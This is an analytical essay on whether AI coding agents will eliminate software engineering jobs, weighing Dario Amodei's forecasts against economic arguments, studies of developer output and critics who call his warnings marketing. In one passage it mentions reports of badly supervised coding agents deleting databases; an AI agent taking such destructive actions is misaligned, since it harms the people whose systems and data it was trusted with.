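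The breadth of AI's abilities worries Amodei more. Earlier machines replaced one kind of work and left similar work untouched. If software disrupted only finance, a junior analyst could move to consulting or law, which need similar general abilities. AI is improving at all of these at once, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei therefore calls it "a general labor substitute for humans". This is the most important step in his case, because history gives little reason to fear automation that spares most other work. It is also a forecast, since in January 2026 AI was much further ahead in programming than in most other office work and did not yet have the breadth he described.

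He also expects AI to match less able workers before more able ones. He wrote that Anthropic's models had progressed from "a mediocre coder" to "a very strong coder", and he feared that people of lower intellectual ability would become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass", since ability is harder to change than skills. The idea fits his expectation that Anthropic will need fewer junior staff before it needs fewer intermediate ones. But it describes junior engineers poorly, because most of them lack experience rather than ability and would gain that experience if someone hired them. Douthat raised this problem about law, asking whether the apprentice roles would disappear and leave only the senior ones. Amodei said he had meant this when he warned about entry-level work, and wondered how anyone would then become a senior partner.

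His last reason is that AI would close the gaps that machines usually leave for people. When a machine makes widgets, people may still have to load the raw material, and they keep their jobs because each of them now supports far more widgets. These gaps are the "islands" of human work that Amodei had described in March 2025. In the essay, he explained that AI companies measure what each new model does badly, collect tasks that demonstrate the weakness and train the next model on them. For instance, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people assumed that they always would. He wrote that most such faults disappear within months.

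That record is impressive, but it over-represents weaknesses that are easy to spot and to turn into training tasks, such as hands drawn with the wrong number of fingers. A company learns slowly, and from few examples, whether a design will still be easy to maintain in five years, so training on that would be harder.

Amodei also argued, in response to people who think the market will protect workers, that comparative advantage could fail if AI became thousands of times more productive than people. He had invoked the principle himself in March 2025. Even a small cost of dealing with a person might then outweigh the benefit, and any remaining wages could be very low. A month after making this argument, he told Kamath that comparative advantage was "surprisingly powerful". The two remarks are consistent if he meant that it protects people during the centaur phase but much less afterwards.

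Douthat pointed out that hospitals still employ radiologists although AI has long been good at reading scans. Amodei replied that patients may not want a machine to tell them they have cancer. He thought some jobs need a human touch but named writing code as one that does not.

He opened the essay by cautioning that nothing in it was meant to "communicate certainty or even likelihood". He was more confident about jobs. He told Patel he was 90% sure that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for millions of copies of a model more capable than the best human experts. He put the odds of this happening within one to three years at about even, which he called a hunch.

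### How much of this the code-share figures support

The figures for how much code Claude writes strongly support the start of Amodei's sequence but offer very little support for the end. They show that Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it in little more than a year, while some of the company's engineers turned to editing. They do not show how much supervision Claude still needs, whether customers will buy ten times as much software, or when an engineer's help stops being useful.

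Other evidence in the essay suggests that the centaur phase would last for some time beyond January. Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person about four hours. At that rate, someone still has to check the work to find out which tasks failed. He also reported that the model, then Anthropic's newest, had beaten every candidate in the company's history on an interview test for performance engineers. That is a remarkable result, but most of the job doesn't consist of short, well-defined problems like those in an interview.

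Patel asked Amodei how much more productive the coding models had made people, regardless of what share of the lines the models wrote. Amodei guessed that the models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. In October 2025 he had said that Anthropic's teams were roughly ten times as productive. The two claims cannot describe the same thing. The tenfold gain may have been in how much code some teams produced, and the 15–20% in how fast the company as a whole progressed.

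Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to both Patel and Kamath, shows how a gap that wide could arise. Under this law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a fraction p of the work no longer takes any time, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If writing code took 15% of the effort of building a model and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only about 18% faster, even though AI wrote every line.

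A company that wanted no extra work done could use a 20% speed-up to manage with about 17% fewer people. That would be a serious loss of jobs, but far less than 90%. Amodei expects the speed-up to keep growing as Anthropic removes one bottleneck after another. Patel asked why there had been no visible "renaissance of software", and cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because a company under such commercial pressure had no time for tools that only felt useful. That pressure makes a large mistake about the gains less likely, but it doesn't show how big they are.

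A precise measure of what AI can do would still leave much of the jobs question open. A Carnegie Endowment review of forecasts about AI and work lists other factors the forecasts depend on, including how fast AI spreads through the economy, how well it can substitute for workers, how firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. The share of code written by AI at one company unusually keen to use it has little bearing on any of these.

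### Who took the warning seriously

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian business software company Zoho, was among the most prominent people to accept Amodei's forecast. "We better pay attention to him," he wrote on X on 6 February, in a post that NE Herald reproduced, because Amodei had "the best coding tool in the world". Vembu advised people "who depend on writing code for a living" to start considering other livelihoods, and included himself, according to Startuppedia. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that he wrote this "with calm acceptance and embrace", not in panic. His view carries some weight because he runs a software company, but he based it on Amodei's standing, so his post is not independent evidence for the forecast.

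Many people in Silicon Valley felt that something had already changed. In late February, Axios described a "frenzy" over coding agents that was still largely confined to software engineering. It quoted James Wang, a marketing director at the chip company Cerebras, who said that in 25 years of following technology he had never felt a larger gap than the one separating the million or so people using Claude and OpenAI's Codex from everyone else.

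Hassabis accepted part of the warning. He told the Davos audience that AI might begin to affect internships and junior jobs in 2026, and that he himself could feel a slowdown in hiring. But he expected new and perhaps more meaningful jobs to appear over the next five years, as they had after earlier breakthroughs. He thought human-level AI was five to ten years away and called what would follow it "uncharted territory".

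Investors also sold software shares in early February, but their reasons are less clear. In Douthat's interview with Amodei, the two men mentioned turbulence in the shares of legal research companies, which some people had attributed to Anthropic, but they left the cause open. Even if AI was the cause, those investors may not have expected demand for software engineers to fall. Amodei told Kamath that when software becomes easier to write, some companies lose the advantages that protect them from competitors. A shareholder could sell for that reason alone, expecting customers to build their own tools or buy them from a cheaper rival, and either might mean more work for programmers.

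## The case that software work will change or grow

Cheaper software could mean more work for programmers even if AI writes all the code. People who hold this view mostly accept Anthropic's figures for how much of its code Claude writes, but they don't think anyone can learn much about jobs from those figures.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in June 2026. They argue that better models alone will not cause mass layoffs. They chose software as their test because AI has progressed furthest there and few regulations slow its use, so if engineers keep their jobs, most other professions should be safer still.

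### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers. The first is deciding what to build, which means framing the problem, specifying what the software must do and making a plan. The second is executing the plan by designing and writing the code. The third is delivering the result, which includes testing the software, connecting it to other systems and maintaining it. Engineers switch between these layers throughout a project. They say AI has compressed the second layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

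Suppose a hospital wants a system to remind patients of their appointments. Someone has to find out which privacy rules apply and decide what to do about patients who share a phone. Someone also has to connect the system to the hospital's records, check that it never sends one patient's details to another, and fix it when it breaks. A coding agent might take a few minutes to write the program that sends the messages, but the hospital could still wait months for a system it can use.

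Surveys of developers' hours do not show why a person has to do this other work, so Narayanan and Kapoor turned to engineers' own accounts. They found three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, checking the result and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the code and the business deeply enough to do the other two.

The best evidence for such bottlenecks comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studies more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's records to help establish when each adopted an AI tool. It compares each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocompletion to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the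 packaged versions that users install.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study for an eightfold rise in lines of code and a 30% rise in releases, but these figures come from different sets of tools. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code about eightfold and releases by 20%, while all the tools together raised lines of code about 17-fold and releases by 30%. Either pair supports their argument better than the one they used.

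Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have adopted it just as they started a busy project. That would exaggerate the gains, but probably in releases as well as code, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### Why they think better models will not remove the rest

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI will take over more and more decisions. But once every company can hand a particular decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. They recommend Fred Brooks's 40-year-old essay *No Silver Bullet*, which distinguishes the essential complexity of working out exactly what the software should do from accidental complexity, such as clumsy programming languages, which is the only kind that better tools reduce.

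They give a different reason for the delivery layer. Teams have to answer for what they ship, and today's AI is so unreliable that shipping critical code without testing and understanding it would threaten a company's survival. If AI became reliable, society could still choose to keep people accountable through professional norms, liability law and regulation. An engineer would then be like a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting.

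This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker. Better models could overcome AI's unreliability. The case would then rest on norms and law, but they picked software partly because it has "very few regulatory barriers". A rule that someone must answer for the software also doesn't determine how many people are needed, since one person with better tools may replace many, as a crane operator replaced a gang of labourers.

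Some critics object that companies will stop paying people to supervise AI because supervision costs too much. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of badly supervised agents deleting databases spread widely because such carelessness is still unusual. They admit that nobody has good data on how common the carelessness is.

Supervising coding agents takes time at present. In SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions from open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits. Code that developers committed with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written without AI. The developers volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical.

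By July, Narayanan was making a stronger claim. In a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he depicted work as a hamburger whose patty had shrunk while its buns, which stood for deciding and delivering, had grown, according to Fortune (2026). The June essay had described those two layers as largely unchanged. If they are growing, AI creates some of the work that keeps engineers employed, but each engineer also gains less from AI.

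Narayanan and Kapoor think individual engineers' careers might be rocky even if overall demand stays healthy, and they planned a second essay on why. They note that employment has been shrinking among workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as programmers rather than developers, and they think AI is speeding up the decline.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that people in other jobs will not replace engineers by building their own software. The inventors and promoters of the earlier programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL raised hopes of such a replacement, but it never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacle was always judgment rather than learning to write code.

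### Cherny's mixed forecast

Cherny expects almost everyone to build software. In February 2026 he said the title of software engineer would "start to go away" by the end of the year and that "builder" would replace it. "It's going to be painful for a lot of people," he said, according to Munis. He said he still checked Claude's code because he didn't think engineers could be "totally hands-off" yet.

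In May he agreed with critics who say that engineering involves much more than typing. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he estimated that he had once spent about half his day typing code and the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. His much-quoted remark that coding was solved applied only to "the kinds of coding that I do", on fairly new and simple codebases. Claude still made mistakes on the large, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA.

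Cherny expected many companies to need fewer engineers, because each engineer would get more done, and many others to need more, because they could start more products. Anthropic was hiring as fast as it could and was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers". In his January essay, Amodei had similarly distinguished companies that use AI for "cost savings" from those that use it for "innovation", and he expected the market to produce both. Anthropic is an extreme case of a company with more to build. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, as Amodei told Patel, so its hiring is weak evidence of what a bank or an insurer will do.

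Asked whether there would be more engineers in three years, Cherny predicted "100 times more" people writing code or using agents to write it. At a conference in June, he said that 50 million people in the world had been able to code in the past (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). A hundred times that is five billion, well over half the world's population, so he can't have been counting paid jobs. The prediction makes sense only if it includes anyone who asks an agent for a small program. Cherny likes to compare Claude Code to the printing press, which helped turn reading and writing from a specialist's trade into a common skill, though few of the people who learned to write became scribes.

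Developers disagreed about the new title "builder". Some told LeadDev that it strips engineering of its complexity (*Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?*, 2026).

Cherny's view of the longer term is closer to Amodei's than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor think engineers will always need a deep understanding of the system, but Cherny said in February that understanding the principles beneath the code would not matter "in a year or two". In June he said Anthropic had removed one bottleneck after another by having Claude write code, then review it, with a person still giving the final approval, and then do much of the routine work on security and maintenance. Claude had also begun to propose features after scanning bug reports and users' messages, he said, and on many mornings he woke to find pull requests that it had come up with and tested.

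Some of this work belongs to the deciding and delivering layers, so those layers had stayed human partly because AI's abilities were limited. However, Cherny was describing his own product and may have exaggerated. He said the team of Claude reviewers caught "pretty much every bug", but in Anthropic's own test, its automated reviewer caught only about a third.

### How much more each engineer can produce

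Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining human work limits gains in output. Suppose coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI removes 90% of that. Each project still takes 64% of the original time, with 60% for other work and 4% for coding. Output per engineer rises by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. To raise it tenfold, AI would have to remove 90% of the whole job.

The result depends on how much time engineers spend coding, and estimates vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that reviewed existing studies and found a range of 9% to 61%. The consultancy Bain puts writing and testing code at about 25% to 35% of the development process, according to Dubach. If AI removes 90% of the coding in each case, output per engineer changes as follows.

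| Share of time spent coding | Output per engineer, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 9% (lowest study in the 2019 review) | 1.09 times |
| 25% to 35% (Bain, including testing) | 1.29 to 1.46 times |
| 40% (the example above) | 1.56 times |
| 50% (Cherny's estimate of his own day) | 1.82 times |
| 61% (highest study in the 2019 review) | 2.22 times |

Every figure is far below ten, but even a modest gain could eliminate many jobs. If customers wanted no more software than before, a factor of 1.56 would let the industry manage with 36% fewer engineers.

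The calculation assumes that AI creates no extra work and that the rest of the job takes as long as before. If supervising agents took another 10% of the engineer's original time, the factor in the example would fall from 1.56 to 1.35. If AI instead halved the time spent on everything except coding, the factor would rise to 2.9. Progress on meetings, design and review would therefore raise the factor more than further progress on coding.

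Demirer and colleagues allow for a more gradual bottleneck. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort. At zero, a project needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra review. Above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewers. They estimate the value at 0.25, which means people are hard to replace at the later stages.

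In their model, if AI produces unlimited output at one stage while human effort at the next stays fixed, output at the next stage can grow by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises for each 1% more it receives from the stage before. If σ is 0.25 and θ is 0.5 (the value of θ is only an illustration chosen here), the limit is 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

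The limit disappears, however, if AI can also do all the later stages without human review. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint could loosen if models write code that needs less checking, or take on work closer to the final release. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI isn't good at. The study therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of where the bottlenecks have been, but not their claim that better models won't remove them.

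### Whether customers will buy enough software

Higher output per engineer doesn't have to reduce employment if customers buy more software. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to price.

Suppose the cost of software and the labour it needs both fall tenfold. If the elasticity is ε, customers buy 10^ε times as much. Each piece of software takes a tenth of the labour, so employment is multiplied by 10^(ε − 1). The last column below shows the same calculation for the smaller 1.56-fold gain in the Amdahl example.

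| Elasticity of demand | Software bought after a tenfold fall | Employment after a tenfold fall | Employment after a 1.56-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.80 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 1.25 times |

Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Human bottlenecks make either change smaller, limiting both the worst job losses for engineers and the hiring boom that optimists expect.

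The formula assumes that companies pass all their savings on to customers, that engineers' pay doesn't change, and that the elasticity stays the same however far the price falls. It also assumes that labour and price fall by the same factor, which they may not, because AI costs money to run. If AI cut the labour a hundredfold but the price only tenfold, customers with an elasticity of 1.5 would buy 32 times as much software, but employment would still fall to 0.32 of its old level. The elasticity would have to be 2 to keep employment steady.

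*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says the Jevons paradox raises demand for an occupation if customers are sensitive to price and technology cannot easily replace the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor believe software meets both conditions. They call software highly "price elastic" but give no number. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 can't supply one, because it describes how AI and people work together, not how customers respond to prices. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the size of customers' response as an open question, which is a fairer summary of the evidence.

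Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on history. The number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions, while the amount of software grew a millionfold. They contrast this with farming, where demand stopped growing because people can eat only so much. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code, and nearly all office work could use more software. This history is good evidence that people keep finding new uses for software, but weaker evidence that falling prices drove the growth, because computers also became far cheaper in those decades and spread to almost every office and home. People would have bought much more software even if its price had never fallen.

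More recent evidence from app stores is discouraging. Demirer and colleagues found that since mid-2025 the number of new apps had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less in Google's Play Store and hardly changed on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor answer, plausibly, that consumer apps compete for a limited amount of attention, whereas businesses still do many things by hand that software could do. They also say that most engineers work for companies outside the software industry, and the app-store figures do not cover the software such companies build for themselves.

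Fortune (2026) raised the same doubt about office work in general, asking whether lower prices would bring in previously unserved customers or whether fewer people would simply do the existing work. Accounting software, for instance, eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the wider accounting industry grew. Software work could follow that pattern, with more jobs for people who design systems and fewer for those who mainly write code.

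Some companies also need the optimistic view to be right. GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, predicts "more software and builders than ever". The developer Simon Willison (2026) shares that hope but advised taking GitLab's opinion with "a big grain of salt". GitLab's share price had halved in a year, and its business depends on software engineering continuing to grow.

### Where Amodei and his critics part

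Amodei accepts much of this case, and he used both the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law in May 2026. But he replies that AI may take over the remaining human work before demand has time to grow.

Employment depends on how much software people buy and how much human labour each piece of it needs. If AI halves that labour every year, sales have to double every year to keep employment level. Sales may not grow that fast, because customers need time to find new uses for software and reorganise their work around it, and this delay could hurt engineers. For example, a software company might start using agents this year and stop hiring, while the hospitals that could buy more of its products take five years to decide what to buy.

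The two sides disagree most about whether people will always have to do some minimum share of software work. If people always have to do at least 10% of the work that a piece of software takes today, employment would recover once sales had grown tenfold, however good AI became. If that share can keep falling towards zero, sales would have to keep growing without limit to sustain employment. Amodei expects no lasting minimum, writing in January that "in the end AI will be able to do everything". Narayanan and Kapoor think competition and accountability will maintain one.

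Competition can sustain demand for engineers only if people remain better than AI at some of the decisions that matter. In chess, people lost that advantage, and the period when human-computer teams ("centaurs") could beat computers alone ended. Accountability could sustain demand longer, because a law can require an engineer's approval even if AI checks the work better. But the minimum number of engineers needed would then depend on lawmakers rather than on engineers' skill, and it could be very low if one engineer can approve the work of hundreds of agents.

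Claude became better able to lead development tasks at Anthropic during 2026, which supports Amodei's view that the human share of the work is falling but does not show how far it will fall. The effect on jobs in the wider economy was still modest. A Federal Reserve study found that annual growth in US coding employment had slowed by about 3 percentage points since ChatGPT's release.

A fall in software employment need not leave engineers permanently out of work. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards expects companies to run with fewer people but calls the idea of a new idle class "borderline absurd". She says that unemployment in the United States lasts less than three months on average, and that the occupations exposed to AI employ too few of the country's 170 million workers for the worst predictions to come true.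 Her argument relies on experience with earlier technologies, so it would be weaker if AI replaced labour as broadly as Amodei expects.

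## The charge that the warnings serve Anthropic's business

Some of Amodei's critics ignore his economic reasoning and point to what he sells. After his first warning about office jobs, CNN (2025) wrote that he "is also a salesman." It argued that if the head of a soda company announced that soda-making technology was about to ruin the world economy, people would think he was lying or detached from reality, yet people listen when technology executives talk that way.

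### What Anthropic stood to gain

A coding agent is worth more to a customer who thinks it can do an engineer's job than to one who thinks it only helps engineers. Suppose a company pays 100 engineers $200,000 each, or $20 million a year. If its managers believe an agent saves a tenth of the engineers' time, they should pay at most about $2 million a year for it. If they believe it can replace half the engineers, they might pay up to $10 million. A forecast that AI will soon do most of an engineer's job could therefore raise the most they would pay fivefold, even if the agent had not improved. Such a forecast also matters to investors, because a company that might capture a large part of what the world spends on wages is worth far more than one that sells programming tools.

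Anthropic had a large financial stake in both beliefs in early 2026. On 12 February, 17 days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, the company announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). That was about 27 times its run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) of $14 billion, a price that makes sense only if investors expected enormous growth. Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that revenue, a figure that had more than doubled since the start of the year, according to the announcement as quoted by Willison (2026).

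Anthropic was also planning to go public, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* noted at the time. By mid-June it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). Its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the company ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, according to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

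Critics concluded that Amodei's warnings served Anthropic's business. Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO* (2026) carried a headline in May about a "$900 billion reason" for his talk of lost jobs, presumably meaning the company's valuation. In Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about corporate communication, said of AI executives' public statements in general that "it's part fundraising", and probably a little ego too.

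Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on how Claude affects the labour market, told TIME that it could seem as if the company was "speaking out of both sides of our mouths", according to Hvylya.

### False, insincere or wrong to build

Critics often treat three complaints as one: that Amodei's forecast is false, that he doesn't believe it, and that he is wrong to build what he warns about. Each complaint needs different evidence, and someone who accepts one may have to give up another.

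Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the best-known person to call the forecast false. In June 2025 he said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). In spring 2026 he said it was "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs (Fortune, 2026). He called such talk "counter-productive, and in fact hurtful" (The National, 2026) and said that some people adopt a "God complex" once they become chief executives. He didn't name anyone in the 2026 remarks, but the 50% figure came from Amodei.

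As evidence, Huang estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the past couple of years, and he pointed to radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted ten years ago that machines would make radiologists obsolete. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reports that AI is now used almost everywhere in the field, yet there is a shortage of radiologists, and that Hinton has admitted putting too much weight on image analysis.

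Neither point refutes Amodei. A count of jobs created leaves out jobs lost and covers the past, while his forecast reached up to five years ahead. Radiology is a good warning against predicting that an occupation will end just because AI can do one of its tasks. But Amodei himself distinguishes tasks from jobs, and his forecast depends on AI learning to do the other tasks as well.

The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) listed Huang among the people who accuse Amodei of marketing. Huang's remark about a God complex isn't an accusation of marketing, because someone with a God complex is overconfident and believes what he says.

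Others on both the left and right question Amodei's motives. When he proposed rules for AI companies in June 2026, The New Republic mocked his plan to protect people from "the products that are making him rich". The next month, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Nvidia had made a similar accusation in 2025, when a spokesperson said that "lobbying for regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to shut out rivals, would stifle innovation. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that statement in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, and also reported that Amodei called the idea that he wants to control the whole industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard."

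The accusation of regulatory capture applies better to Amodei's warnings about dangerous models than to his warnings about jobs. A rule requiring expensive tests for every powerful model could hurt small competitors, while wage insurance for laid-off programmers would not.

A milder version of the charge can be true even if Amodei believes everything he wrote. In January, Fortune (2026) wrote that his essay was not insincere, but that his recipe for a safe future "aligns well with Anthropic's existing brand positioning", which is hard to dispute.

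Huang also has a financial interest in the debate. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so it gains if the public and politicians are relaxed about AI. Amodei campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, which would cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia also invested in Anthropic's February funding round, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*, so Huang was criticising a company his own firm holds shares in. A financial interest is therefore no more reason to dismiss Amodei's warning than to dismiss Huang's reassurance.

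The complaint that Amodei should not build what he warns about applies only if he believes his warnings. If he privately expected few job losses, he would be guilty of hype, but not of knowingly putting people out of work. Axios noted the tension in May 2025, when Amodei described his fears after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to code. He answered that nobody can "step in front of the train and stop it", and that the most anyone can do is steer it ten degrees. On a podcast in July 2025, he also gave a personal reason for wanting AI soon. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, and Amodei hopes AI will speed up such advances.

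The train argument is partly right, because OpenAI and Google also sell coding agents, and programmers would keep using them if Anthropic closed. But Amodei told Bloomberg in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality", according to the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If so, Anthropic has probably made any coming job losses happen sooner, leaving people less of the time he says they need to adjust.

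### The change of tone in May 2026

At Anthropic's financial services briefing in New York on 5 May 2026, Amodei shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, in which making work cheaper can lead customers to buy more of it. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them ten times as productive. He added almost immediately that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining an economy more than usual could bring "weird behaviors and this big disruption."

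In the Fortune article *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) offered two explanations for the more hopeful language. New evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or talk of a bloodbath might have become too damaging socially and politically while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation.

Three weeks later Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, linked the change to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing, each at an estimated company value of $1 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said he was "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by then. In June Axios also linked the change to the share sales, but mentioned growing public anger at AI too. Fear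 may also have played a part. In April OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had urged the industry's leaders to tone down their language as some of them faced personal attacks, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*.

Rogelberg wrote that both Altman and Amodei were "admitting they were wrong". Only Altman did, and Amodei's statements over the previous year changed much less than the headlines suggested.

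| Date | What he said about the near term | What he said about later |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Businesses mostly use AI to help their workers | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years |
| October 2025 | A company needs as many engineers as before, perhaps more | No forecast of job losses in the Dreamforce remarks |
| January and February 2026 | Demand for engineers may rise while people and AI work together | Demand for engineers will eventually fall by 90% |
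| 5 May 2026 | People do the remaining 10% and become far more productive | AI's speed could cause a "big disruption" |
| June 2026 | AI will create new economic opportunities | There is a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss |

The hopeful half of what Amodei said beside Dimon was more than six months old, and he had already called it a passing stage in January. The timing of his Bloomberg interview is even better evidence. Bloomberg recorded it on 30 April, five days before he appeared with Dimon, according to a photo caption in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In the interview, Amodei said he was "still the same order of concern". He called the gain in productivity "the usual hump", which lasts until automation gets close to 100%. He also said there were already signs at Anthropic that for some engineers'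 work it was better to let the AI "just do the thing".

In late May, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah also told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The article presented the two companies as opponents on the question. In June, Amodei repeated to ABC News his figures of 10% to 20% unemployment and half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost, according to The News International.

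Amodei may have become a little less confident that AI will cause lasting job loss. In January he said he would "bet pretty strongly against" displaced workers finding new kinds of work as farmers once did. On 30 April he said he was "truly uncertain" about the long run, and by June he was calling lasting job loss a "decent possibility". The wording is softer, but an essay meant to win over lawmakers calls for more caution than a podcast. He also referred readers, in a footnote, to his January argument that AI's pace might overwhelm the Jevons paradox.

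Fortune's first explanation adds little, because Amodei's view had hardly changed. He cited no new evidence on 5 May, only recent arguments by two economists. The second explanation is more plausible as an account of what he chose to emphasise. He was speaking to the financial press beside the head of a large bank, at an event where Anthropic was promoting its services to such firms, and most speakers would lead with the good news in that setting.

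### Amodei's replies

When Axios asked Amodei about the accusation of hype in May 2025, he said the sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He was asking people to compare the consequences of two possible mistakes. A government that prepares for job losses that never come wastes some money, while one that ignores a true warning because it came from someone with a product to sell leaves people without help when they need it. This is a reasonable point, but it applies to any alarming forecast and matters only if the forecast has a fair chance of being true.

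Amodei has also said repeatedly that he is obliged to speak. In *Adolescence* he argued that the money in AI discourages speaking out, calling the technology "such a glittering prize" that societies find it hard to restrain. Axios took this to mean that leaders would be tempted to play down the risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he warned about displacement so that policymakers and companies could adapt in time. He called lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and said he wanted to prevent it. He also rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing".

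Amodei's complaint about the press is partly fair. He told Bloomberg that people cut his remarks down to three seconds of "doom is coming", and that he had always said he didn't know what would happen. That describes the May 2025 interview well enough, since he said only that AI "could" eliminate half of those jobs, but it doesn't fit his February 2026 remark to Patel about a 90% fall in demand for engineers, "which I think will happen".

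In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were damaging the industry and said he ought to be a more positive advocate (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*). Amodei replied on X that people distrust AI because they have distrusted companies and governments for decades. He did not think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win them back (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that curing cancer would, but that promising to cure it would not. He conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that, until they did, honesty about the risks was "the right thing on the merits" and no worse for public trust than avoiding the subject.

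That last argument makes his candour look less like a sacrifice. Amodei told Bloomberg that businesses, which are Anthropic's main customers, "care a lot about trust". A reputation for telling unwelcome truths may help Anthropic sell Claude to them.

### How to tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch

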